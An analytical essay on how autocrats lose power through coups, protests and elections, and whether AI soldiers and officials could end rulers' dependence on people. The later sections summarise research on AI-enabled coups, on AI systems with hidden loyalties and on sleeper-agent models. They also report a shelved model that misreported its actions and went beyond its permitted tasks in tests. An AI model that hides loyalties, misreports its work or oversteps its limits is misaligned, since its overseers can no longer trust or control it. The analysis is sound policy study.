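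A ruler faces a similar choice about his armed forces. He can protect himself by setting up a separate force that answers only to him and giving it the best resources, but this leaves the rest of the army with less to fight with. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) describes Niger as effectively having two armies. Since Tiani took power in 2023, the presidential guard has received the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units near the borders have been losing men to jihadist groups.

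The soldiers who mutinied in August 2026 came mostly from those front-line units. They were short of ammunition and reinforcements, so dismissing or promoting generals would have done little for them. They outnumbered the guard troops sent against them, and the junta needed Russia's Africa Corps, which has only 200 to 300 personnel in Niger, to defeat them. The junta's measures had protected it fairly well from its generals but left it vulnerable to its junior soldiers and dependent on a foreign government that could withdraw its troops. This is one case, and Niger's army might have struggled against the jihadists even with a fairer share of the equipment.

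The force that protects a ruler can also overthrow him. Tiani had commanded the presidential guard for twelve years when he deposed Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. A guard strong enough to defeat the rest of the army is also strong enough to seize the palace, but a ruler who weakens the guard to prevent a coup may leave it unable to defend him. AFP's *Niger appoints new chief of staff after thwarted mutiny* (2026) reports that Tiani gave no reason for replacing his armed forces chief of staff after the mutiny.

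The number of coups also understates how much the fear of them shapes autocratic government, because a ruler who defused a serious coup threat would leave no coup to count. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders change political institutions to head off threats before they materialize, concentrating power when insiders are the greater danger and liberalizing when the public is.

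Both trade-offs exist because a ruler has to delegate to people with their own ambitions. AI officers that were capable and reliably loyal would remove these trade-offs.

### Recent coups and what followed them

Coups have become more common in Africa since 2020. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven between 2020 and 2025, using Powell and Thyne's data, in countries including Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. The Guardian Nigeria lists ten over about the same period. The difference may be Chad, where the army installed a dead president's son in 2021, which only some lists count as a coup. Powell and Thyne's data show 111 successful coups and 112 attempts in Africa since 1950. The 112 are presumably failed attempts, which would mean that about half of all attempts failed.

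Between 2002 and 2020, the median coup leader held power for 22 days before transferring it, according to a study by Powell and Hammou cited by Yekple and Mitkov. Since 2020, coup leaders have mostly kept power. Those in Chad and Gabon held elections that confirmed them in office, and the Gabonese general won more than 90 percent of the vote. As of March 2026, according to Yekple and Mitkov, none of the other coups since 2020 had led to a return to civilian rule.

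Mali's junta promised elections for February 2024 and then put them off indefinitely. In 2025 it banned political parties and gave its leader, Assimi Goïta, a renewable five-year term without a vote. In Guinea-Bissau the army seized power on 26 November 2025, three days after a general election, and promised a one-year transition. allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) reports that repression of political parties followed instead. On the first anniversary of the coup the junta set elections for November 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026).

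Afrobarometer, a research network, surveyed 39 African countries and found that 66 percent of respondents rejected military rule, but 54 percent would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Yekple and Mitkov find that most supporters of intervention want soldiers to remove a bad government and then leave.

Most of the recent coups overthrew governments that were at least partly elected, so they more often started an autocracy than ended one. Only a few clearly replaced one autocrat with another. In September 2022 Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Paul-Henri Damiba, who had himself seized power in Burkina Faso that January. In 2023 officers in Gabon removed Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled since 1967.

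*Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that leaders who take power in a coup have significantly shorter tenures than those who extend their own rule by manipulating the existing system. Part of the gap is probably a selection effect, since leaders who can rewrite the rules to stay in office already have a lot of power.

The conditions that led to one coup can also lead to the next. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP 2026) separates the institutional roots of coups from the political developments that precede them and the events that trigger them. Niger's army justified its 2023 coup by citing the government's failure against the jihadists. Security then got worse, and three years later the same failure turned soldiers against the junta. Blocking every plot would have kept the junta's leader, Tiani, in office, but his soldiers would still have been angry.

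### Whether preventing coups would prevent democracy

If coups mostly replace one autocrat with another, a technology that prevented them would do more to keep individual rulers in office than to stop countries becoming democratic. Data from 1946 to 2010 broadly support that premise. Geddes and colleagues find that under a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy. They also report preliminary evidence that dictatorships are less likely to democratize if they are forced from power or end violently.

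Coups account for a smaller share of regime collapses than of rulers' falls. In a 2018 book, Geddes, Wright and Frantz attribute 35 percent of autocratic collapses since 1945 to coups. If coups were impossible and every other risk stayed the same, the failure rate for regimes would drop from just under 5 percent a year to a little over 3 percent, and their half-life would rise from 14 years to about 21. For individual rulers, removing the 45 percent of cases in which insiders ousted them would raise the average tenure from about 7 years to about 13. Neither change would bring regimes or rulers close to permanence. The other risks might not stay the same, since a faction that cannot stage a coup may start a civil war.

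The main evidence on the other side is that many African coups after the Cold War eventually led to elections, as Yekple and Mitkov note. But a handover within 22 days leaves almost no time to hold a vote, so at least half of the transfers between 2002 and 2020 probably went to interim or restored governments. Some of these coups had also removed elected leaders, and restoring elections after such a coup is not a gain for democracy. Yekple and Mitkov also cite research by Marianne Dahl and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, who found that coups lead to democratic transitions mainly where large numbers of people mobilize at the same time. Recent juntas have made such mobilization much harder by banning protests and jailing critics.

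Coups also have an indirect effect, though, because the threat of one stops a ruler from taking all power for himself. Without that threat, more rulers would become established autocrats, and personalist regimes are the least likely of the main types to give way to democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's findings imply the opposite, that fear of insiders leads rulers to concentrate power. But a ruler whom no insider could threaten would have even less reason to share it.

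Many transitions to democracy also depend on part of the ruling group changing sides, even when protests start the process. In Tunisia, Ben Ali's 1987 coup replaced one autocrat with another, whereas his own fall in 2011 led toward democracy with the help of his former supporters. A technology that kept a ruler's officers and ministers loyal might have prevented both changes.

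## Pressure from the public: protest, elections and refusal to repress

The public has removed fewer autocrats than insiders have. Popular uprisings and public pressure to democratize account for about a fifth of the removals in Svolik's count. This understates the public's role, because protest often persuades officers and ministers to abandon a ruler, as in Tunisia, and because the count leaves out rulers who left office after losing an election. Djuve and colleagues find a strong link between low income and regime breakdown through popular uprisings. An autocracy that AI made rich might therefore face fewer uprisings, though the link is a correlation and may depend on the money reaching the public.

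### How a protest grows

People who dislike a ruler usually hide it, for much the same reasons that discontented officers do. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, and used it to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part. Someone who would never march alone may join a large crowd, because the police cannot arrest everyone and the protest is more likely to succeed. A small protest shows other opponents of the ruler that they are not alone, and if enough of them join, the larger crowd draws in more cautious people.

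Suppose 10,000 people in a city will protest whatever happens. Another 20,000 will join once they see 10,000 on the streets, 50,000 more once they see 30,000, and 200,000 more once they see 80,000. The protest grows to 280,000. But if the 20,000 will join only once they see 15,000, the protest stops at 10,000, even though everyone dislikes the ruler as much as in the first case. The ruler's police could hardly tell in advance which case they faced.

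Besides marching, a large movement can stop cooperating with the regime. Nepstad (2012) points out that a general strike deprives a regime of the skills and labour it needs to function. According to *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020), strikes, boycotts and sanctions in South Africa led many white business owners to voice support for the movement against apartheid. In Sudan in 2019, labour unions or professional associations stopped cooperating with the regime, and Omar al-Bashir, whose rule had looked unshakeable, fell that April.

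Violence against a peaceful crowd sometimes strengthens the movement, which researchers call backfire. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) describes how Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a funeral procession in Dili, East Timor, in November 1991. A British filmmaker recorded the massacre, which caused outrage abroad, and the independence movement began to recruit Indonesians against President Suharto. Backfire was slow here, as East Timor did not vote for independence until 1999, after Suharto had fallen. It is not dependable either, since across the nonviolent campaigns in the study, government violence had no statistically detectable effect on the outcome.

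### Whether soldiers and police fire

A soldier ordered to shoot has to weigh what happens to him if the ruler survives against what happens if the ruler falls. If he refuses and the ruler survives, he suffers a harm c, such as prison or execution. If he fires, he suffers a harm m from the killing itself, which is greater if the people in front of him could be his neighbours, and a further harm t, such as a trial or revenge, if the ruler falls. Let q be the chance that the ruler falls. Refusing is the better choice when (1 − q) × c is less than m + q × t, which means q must be greater than (c − m) / (c + t).

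If c is 10, t is 5 and the soldier does not mind the killing at all (m is 0), he refuses only when he thinks the ruler has more than a two in three chance of falling. If m is 4, he refuses when he thinks that chance is above 40 percent. If m is greater than c, he refuses even when he is sure the ruler will survive. As with coups, each refusal makes the next one safer.

Serbia in 2000 shows how security forces can have more to lose by repressing protesters than by refusing. Slobodan Milošević called an early presidential election that September and lost, but the electoral commission denied his opponent an outright win. Coal miners went on strike, and police sent to break the strike backed off when crowds arrived to support it. On 5 October hundreds of thousands of people converged on Belgrade. The police used tear gas, but security forces refused orders to shoot, and Milošević conceded the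 next day. Police and protesters came from the same towns, and opposition leaders had talked beforehand with the commander of a special police unit. It was also widely known that Milošević had lost the vote, so his chances of staying in power looked poor.

Bahrain's government crushed a nonviolent movement in 2011, and its soldiers and police fired on protesters, even though a far larger share of the population marched than in Serbia. Reports put the largest marches at 100,000 people or more, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. But Bahrain's royal family is Sunni and most of its citizens are Shia. The family had filled the police and army mainly with Sunnis, many of them recruited abroad, so few soldiers and police had relatives in the crowd. In March, Saudi Arabia sent in troops, which made it clear to everyone that the monarchy would probably survive. In the formula, both m and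 q were low.

A ruler can therefore arrange in advance for his men to obey, by recruiting from a loyal minority or by bringing in troops from elsewhere. He can also survive a few refusals. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army corps against the protesters. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order. If a ruler had machines that could not refuse orders, none of these calculations would matter to him.

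Refusal to repress does not always help the public either. In October 2025 soldiers in Madagascar announced that they would not shoot at young people protesting against power and water cuts, and joined the protests. The president fled, and within days the soldiers' colonel had taken power.

### What the records of past campaigns show

Stephan and Chenoweth compiled 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that test, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of violent ones. Chenoweth's later count runs to 2019 and includes 628 campaigns, of which 565 had ended. It counts a campaign as successful only if the government fell or the territory became independent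 within a year of the campaign's peak, but the results are nearly the same.

| | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failed, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 study reports that defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed. By defections they mean large-scale breakdowns in the security forces' execution of orders, not individual desertions. The figure comes from a model that compares the odds of success with the odds of failure, so it multiplies those odds, not the probability of success. If we ignore partial successes, a campaign with odds of one to four (a 20 percent probability of success) would move to nearly twelve to one (about 92 percent). The effect is still very large, but the estimate rests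 on only 94 campaigns. E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book of that name, gives a smaller figure, reporting that defections raise the probability of success by 60 percent.

Even the milder figure probably overstates the effect of defections. Soldiers are more willing to refuse orders when they expect the ruler to fall, so some defect because a campaign is already winning. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only at its peak, without the order of events, and they say they therefore cannot establish causes. Defections were also not essential, since they occurred in only about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe succeeded without them. A ruler whose soldiers stayed loyal could still lose power because his officials stopped working.

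The comparison also did not support one of the study's main hypotheses, that soldiers would defect more readily to a peaceful movement than to an armed one. The estimated effect was in that direction but was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Defections made no significant difference to the success of violent campaigns.

### The dispute over selection and coding

The fairest objection to these figures is that a peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week may leave no trace in the literature, and so never enter the data. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge this as the major limitation of their study, and they asked specialists to name failures they had missed. Suppose they recorded 100 nonviolent campaigns, of which 53 succeeded, and missed another 50 that failed early. The true success rate would be 35 percent. They would have had to miss about 104 to bring it down to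 the 26 percent of violent campaigns. The data on violent campaigns also omit failures, because they come mostly from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which leaves out armed groups that the government destroyed quickly. Counting those groups would lower the violent success rate as well.

The labels "violent" and "nonviolent" are also crude. Stephan and Chenoweth class a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence. A movement that begins peacefully and takes up arms when troops fire on it, as Syria's did in 2011, could therefore count as a violent failure rather than a nonviolent one. Conversely, about 40 percent of the nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's later data had a violent fringe. Chenoweth argues that such fringes make a movement less likely to succeed. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley partly disagree, arguing that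 riots and stone-throwing, short of armed revolt, often accompany moves toward democracy.

A campaign can also count as a success without ending autocracy for long. Egypt's 2011 uprising meets Chenoweth's definition because Mubarak fell within weeks, but the army was back in power two years later. And not every campaign in the data faced an autocracy. Stephan and Chenoweth estimate that each additional point on a democracy scale running from −10 to 10 raised a nonviolent campaign's chances by 23 percent. If that applies to the odds and compounds, a campaign against a government ten points closer to full autocracy would have about one-eighth the odds of success. Peaceful movements have beaten hard regimes, as Chenoweth notes, including Erich Honecker's East Germany, but their success rate against the most closed regimes is probably lower than the overall 51 percent.

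### Why campaigns have succeeded less often since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than 40 percent of the time between the 1960s and about 2010, and as much as 65 percent of the time in the 1990s. Chenoweth considers three changes in the world that might explain why they have succeeded less often since: surviving regimes may be more entrenched, governments may have learned how to divide and provoke movements, and the United States has retreated from promoting democracy. Chenoweth accepts that governments have probably learned something, but finds little historical support for the other two explanations and blames the decline mainly on the movements themselves.

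The average nonviolent campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, and since 2010 the average has been 1.3 percent. In a country of 50 million people, that is a drop from 1.35 million participants to 650,000. Movements also now rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, which take longer to organize but do more economic damage. Organizers can use social media to assemble a crowd overnight without building an organization that can plan or negotiate. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns of 2010 to 2019 had a violent fringe, up from around a third in earlier decades.

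These changes are hard to separate from what governments were doing, and better policing may partly explain the smaller crowds. A government that watches social media and arrests organizers will face smaller crowds and weaker organizations, and governments often infiltrate movements to provoke violence. Repression has also become a little more common. Peace Science Digest, summarizing another study by Chenoweth, reports that 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, against 80 percent between 1900 and 2006, though mass killings became less frequent.

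The lifespan of autocracies depends on the number of successful campaigns as well as the success rate. People launched 96 nonviolent campaigns between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the decade before. If about 60 of the 96 had finished by the end of 2019, a success rate just under 34 percent would mean about 20 successes, compared with 24 in the decade before at a rate of 40 percent. So the number of governments that peaceful movements brought down may have fallen by much less than the success rate.

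### Leaving office by election

Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election in April 2026 after sixteen years in power. Leaders like him, who weaken democratic institutions but keep competitive elections, lose office fairly often. In the Journal of Democracy's *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (2026), the political scientists Javier Corrales and Susan Stokes count 27 elected leaders who have eroded democracy since 1999. Twenty left office before establishing a full autocracy. Six of them, including Orbán, lost a bid for re-election, and six more left because of term limits. Nicaragua and Venezuela became full autocracies, and the other five leaders are presumably still in office.

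These leaders spent nine years in office on average, compared with about seven for an autocrat. But fifteen of the twenty had successors who halted or reversed the erosion, whereas a change of leader in an autocracy seldom leads to democracy. This comparison makes elections look slightly more effective than they are, since a country that still has courts and opposition parties has less to rebuild.

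People may hold back from a protest because they do not know how many others will join. Voters do not need to know this, because everyone votes on the same day and the ballot is secret. The count then makes public the opposition that people had concealed. In all six countries where such a leader lost, turnout surged, which tends to help the opposition. Elections also give a leader's own party a reason to remove him. The African National Congress forced Jacob Zuma to resign as president of South Africa in 2018, when it would soon have to face voters. In Ecuador, party leaders who feared defeat encouraged Rafael Correa not to seek a fourth term, and his successor then turned back toward democracy.

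In a closed autocracy, which holds no competitive elections, nothing forces the ruler to submit to such a test. But many autocrats do hold elections, and some lose power through them. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party lost the presidency in 2000 after holding it for about seventy years. An autocrat who cheats instead may set off the protest he fears and fall to it, as Milošević did, because people can infer from the cheating that they are a majority and that he knows it.

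Venezuela shows how protests and elections can fail when the security forces stay loyal to the ruler. Hugo Chávez lost a referendum on abolishing term limits in 2007 and won a second in 2009 by offering to end them for every office, not only his own. Millions protested against his successor, Nicolás Maduro, in 2017 and 2019. In 2024 the opposition published voting records showing that Maduro had lost the presidential election heavily. The army stayed with him, and he remained president until the United States removed him. Elections can stop an aspiring autocrat, but they are much less effective once he controls the vote count and the forces that would have to enforce the result.

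### What facial recognition has changed

The best evidence on whether AI helps an autocracy contain protest comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020. They identified about 28,000 contracts between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security bodies. One, signed in 2018 with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

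Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), purchases in the following quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This could have happened because fast-growing cities had both more protests and more money. To check this, the researchers repeated the test using only the variation in unrest predicted by the weather, and found a larger effect. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

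Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look useless. To test whether it worked, Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, because some conditions bring more people out than others. Weather that brought people out produced less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and by about half when the police had bought cameras alongside it. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks, which suggests that the effect did not come simply from better-run local government.

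The estimate of a quarter is not very precise, and in the simplest version of the test it is significant only at the 10 percent level. It also concerns small events. The unrest data include demands and threats as well as protests, and people who stay home because of the weather are probably not the regime's most determined opponents. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

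But large protests start small. In the imaginary city above, a camera system that made the second group slightly more cautious would hold the protest at 10,000 people. If that group had needed only 5,000 people to be protesting before it joined, the same system might change nothing. We therefore can't infer much from the average effect of facial recognition on small protests about how often it prevents a revolution, which could be almost never or most of the time.

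China's surveillance did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when crowds in several cities demonstrated against COVID-19 lockdowns and some called for Xi Jinping to step down. The police later traced many participants, partly through their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

A year after buying facial recognition, police departments also hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This leaves fewer officers on the street who might sympathize with a crowd. The technology reduces a ruler's dependence on his police but doesn't end it, because people still have to make the arrests. Other autocracies can buy it as well. Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a security contract in an area with recent unrest.

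In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. At least 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police announced that they would not pursue them. The fine was at most about 500 euros, and a government facing an election within a year had reason not to impose it on so many voters. Protesters in China risk prison, and officials there do not have to win competitive elections.

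## AI systems in place of soldiers, police and officials

Even with facial recognition, people must make the arrests, and they can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that more advanced AI could remove this limit. If AI systems that obeyed only the ruler could do the work of his soldiers, officials and workers, he would need nobody's cooperation. He could even replace the supporters who had helped him take power.

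Davidson and his coauthors assumed AI far more capable than anything that existed in early 2025, with systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

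Their main subject is how a small group could seize power, including in an established democracy. Davidson told the podcast host Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that secretly controlling about 10 percent of a country's military AI would be enough for a coup if the other 90 percent did nothing. Keeping power permanently would take far more than that, because the regime's enforcers would have to work and obey in every crisis for as long as it lasted.

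### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought gives three reasons advanced AI would make it easier for a few people to take power. Office-holders could have AI workforces that obey only them, AI systems could have hidden loyalties, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

A leader has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, but he might be able to have loyalty built into an AI workforce. Davidson and his coauthors do not expect AI systems to be loyal to one leader by default, since many people will press for systems that follow the law and ordinary ethical norms. But leaders have a strong interest in obedient systems, and their office gives them some legitimate authority to demand them. A war or other emergency would leave less time for scrutiny. In one scenario, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of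 state, but nobody has settled which the robots should obey when the two conflict.

This could happen without anyone clearly breaking the law. Davidson pointed out to Filan that military drones have always followed instructions without checking whether they are legal. A US president could argue that robot soldiers should obey the commander-in-chief in the same way. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army. But its text doesn't mention robot soldiers, and he is not confident that a line-by-line reading would rule out an army of them loyal to the president.

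An AI system with a hidden loyalty would seem to serve an army or a ministry while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be in the best position to arrange this, particularly if AI systems had already replaced most of the staff who might notice. Researchers have built demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect, and secretly building it into a well-known model would have been very difficult. Davidson and his coauthors expect such deception to become easier as AI takes over AI research, though they accept that detection methods will improve too.

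Hidden loyalties threaten autocrats as well as democracies. A ruler with an AI guard would have to trust the people who built it, as Niger's elected president had to trust Tiani. The ruler would probably be worse at judging their work than at judging a general.

Exclusive access means a handful of executives or officials can use AI systems far better than anyone else's. Such systems might surpass any human at strategy, persuasion and weapons research. Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs are rising, the first company to automate its own research could pull far ahead, and governments may merge AI projects for security reasons. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever ranked first on one difficult science test.

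Filan asks why other people could not use powerful AI to stop a plot. They might well be able to if AI of similar quality were widely available. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the release of the open Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made it more likely that advanced AI will be cheap to develop and run anywhere. This would make exclusive access less likely, but it would also let more rulers obtain AI enforcers.

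### The work that machines would have to take over

Control of the army is not enough to run a country. Davidson told Filan that after a military coup in Ghana, discontent was so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. He thinks powerful AI would change this, because rulers could use it to replace people who would not cooperate. To do so, they would have to automate the use of force, administration, production and the maintenance of the machines. As of late 2026, some of these are much closer to being automated than others.

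No government has replaced its soldiers or police with machines. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in the war in Ukraine, but people build, launch and repair them, and steer most of them. Policing is harder to automate than killing, because officers have to search homes, tell one person from another, make arrests and guard prisoners. A ruler whose machines could only kill would have to choose between massacring protesters and letting them stay. Davidson expects that a president with a robot army would use no more force than he needed, because he would want people to keep seeing his rule as legitimate, and would probably send protesters home instead of shooting them. Sending them home would require much more capable machines.

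Administration is probably the closest of the four to automation, because so much of it consists of reading, writing and deciding cases on a computer. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, already do some of this work. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use for lack of staff, and that a leader with enough AI officials could use these powers to watch more people or to prosecute his opponents selectively. The main obstacle in 2026 is reliability. A ministry that has to check everything its agents do still needs officials to do the checking, and they can still delay the work.

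Automating production is further off. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that this could fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers. But Davidson and his coauthors accept that robots need significant progress before they can match people at all tasks. A ruler might need to automate only one industry, though, if it earned enough abroad to pay for food and equipment, as oil has for some governments.

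Maintenance is the easiest of the four to overlook, and it may be the last to be automated. Drones need batteries and spare parts, and data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips. Repairs vary and often have to be done by hand in awkward places. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Netherlands. Very capable AI might design robots to do all this work, but until it did, technicians could halt an automated army.

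Automation would have to succeed in all four kinds of work at once, because any kind that still needed people would limit how secure a ruler could become. If refusals in each kind of work gave a regime, say, a 1 percent chance of falling every year, automating three of them perfectly would still leave it with an even chance of falling within 69 years.

### A state that no longer needs its people

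Even without a threat of revolt, rulers have had reason to treat people tolerably, because they needed healthy workers, motivated soldiers and taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this need has encouraged states to pay for public education and extend political rights. It cites South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy after two generations. Tax collection also relies on most people paying without direct force. If AI systems produced most of the economy's output, a government could tax the companies that owned them and would have less reason to invest in its citizens.

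Carvalho applies the same reasoning to economic elites. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and power with the rest of the population partly to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and their factories. AI could weaken this motive by doing the work and helping the authorities suppress dissent. Carvalho thinks the result could be more unequal than feudalism, because the owner of a robot workforce would not need the people a feudal lord depended on. The lord relied on peasants for food, owed them protection in return, and dealt daily with a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith.

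In Carvalho's most extreme example, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and run its household. The family no longer buys or sells much, so the state has few transactions to tax. Carvalho presents this as a danger to democratic government, but an autocrat should worry about it too, because rich families that did not need the state and paid it little would be hard to control.

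Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already live largely on income that does not come from their citizens' work, usually oil revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats them as an example of how a state becomes less dependent on its citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the ruler can use the state's outside income to keep the army and other elites loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, also uses this example and urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their people. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty goes too far, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich and their rulers spend heavily on public jobs and services.

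The Gulf monarchies suggest that a ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may choose to buy their consent anyway. This weakens Carvalho's conclusion that elites would have no reason to pay for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) once AI had replaced labour, though Carvalho says he is describing a worst case. If AI made goods very cheap, such payments would cost the ruler little, and he might think them worthwhile to keep the country quiet. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that generous payments would also give the state power over the people who lived on them. Citizens could therefore be comfortable and still have no means of changing their government.

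Oil money has not made rulers permanent, however. The Shah of Iran had plenty of it, but a strike by oil workers in late 1978 caused production to collapse and helped bring him down within months. An oil state needs fewer of its people than other states do, but those few have enormous leverage. A state that relied on AI would also be vulnerable to strikes by a few essential workers, unless machines did their jobs too.

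### Dependence on engineers, suppliers and AI companies

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI would depend on the people who built and ran it. He might need only a few thousand engineers and technicians instead of an army of 200,000, and he could watch them more closely and pay them much better. But he would depend more on each of them, and a small group can agree on a plan more easily than an army can.

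Forethought replies that AI could replace the engineers too. Once AI systems could do AI research, a few executives could develop new models without other people. This answers the objection only for a ruler who controls such a company. Any other ruler would depend on the executives, who could demand a share of power or take all of it.

Arms manufacturers have long supplied governments without using their weapons to seize power. Davidson told Filan that this is because the weapons need soldiers to use them, and because a country usually buys from several companies, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and if one company supplied the AI for all of them, it would not need to conspire with other companies.

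Carvalho expects the government and the leading AI companies to grow together, because governments will want the economic growth and military strength that AI brings, and the companies will want money, protection and exemptions from regulation. The companies could then punish a customer by cutting off its access to AI or by quietly giving it worse service, which might be hard to detect or prove. Either would be a serious threat to a ruler whose police ran on a supplier's AI.

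An autocrat who replaced his army with imported AI would depend on a foreign government instead of his own officers, much as Niger's junta depended on Russian troops to survive the mutiny of August 2026. Carvalho expects only the United States and China to become AI powers, and expects the United States to gain great leverage over its allies if the best AI remains expensive to build. If advanced AI turns out to be cheap, an autocrat elsewhere could run his own, though he would probably still have to import the chips. It is therefore much more plausible that AI could free a ruler from depending on other people in China, or in a United States that had become an autocracy, than in most of today's autocracies.

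### Whether the machines would obey

A ruler gains little from AI soldiers that ignore his limits, and in late 2026 the most advanced AI systems did not reliably keep to the limits set for them. On 28 September OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also become better at completing complex tasks, so in this case the more capable model was less obedient.

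The tests did not measure loyalty, though. The model seems to have overstepped its limits to finish tasks users had given it, and neither report suggests that it refused orders or worked for anyone else. A ruler might put up with an overzealous enforcer, but he would have more trouble with one that misreported its actions, since he would rely on its accounts to know what his forces were doing.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An autocrat would face the same difficulty with AI police. He would need many people to answer them if they kept asking for permission, and those people could refuse. But AI police that never asked might do things he did not want.

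The decision to shelve the model is weak evidence about later systems. It concerns one model from one company, and Digital Trends reports that OpenAI is investigating what caused the regression and is still refining the model. The next version may behave much better, or it may behave worse as it becomes more capable. An autocrat might set a lower standard than OpenAI did, because he has no customers to lose. Or he might set a higher one, because a mistake by his army could end his rule, while a mistake by an office assistant usually wastes only a few hours of someone's time.

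Davidson responds to the objection that AI may not obey by arguing that it matters whether the ruler knows this. He told Filan that a president who could see that AI was unreliable would be unwise to put it in charge of a robot army, but one who wrongly believed it was loyal might use it to seize power, and could succeed even if the AI later turned on him. So unreliable AI protects the public mainly when the unreliability is visible, and by this reasoning it is good that the tests caught Astra's faults.

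Better alignment would remove this protection. Filan observed that a ruler with a robot army would need the alignment that researchers are trying to achieve. Davidson partly agreed. He thinks solving alignment would raise the risk of this kind of coup if everyone knew it was solved, because rulers would then trust their machines. But he does not treat this as a reason to stop the research, because solving alignment would also help prevent the AI itself from taking over.

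### Resistance to the changeover

Officers and officials might act against the ruler before machines replace them. An officer who expects to be useless to the ruler in five years has a reason to act while the ruler still needs him. The transition could therefore be unusually dangerous for the ruler, as the early stages of a purge are.

Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put his directives first. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow him to continue. The scenario is plausible, but it is only an illustration, and the people who resist in it are unarmed. Armed soldiers who saw their army's budget going to machines might well react as Niger's neglected front-line units did.

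*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests why there might be no clear moment to resist. Governments would adopt AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with other countries' armies, and each step might look harmless. Some of the attraction would be political from the start, because AI officials that stay under control do not build their own power bases or refuse orders out of conviction. Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition reduced their hiring, which is a small example of how such a change can go unopposed, since a department that shrinks this way dismisses nobody and so gives people less to protest against.

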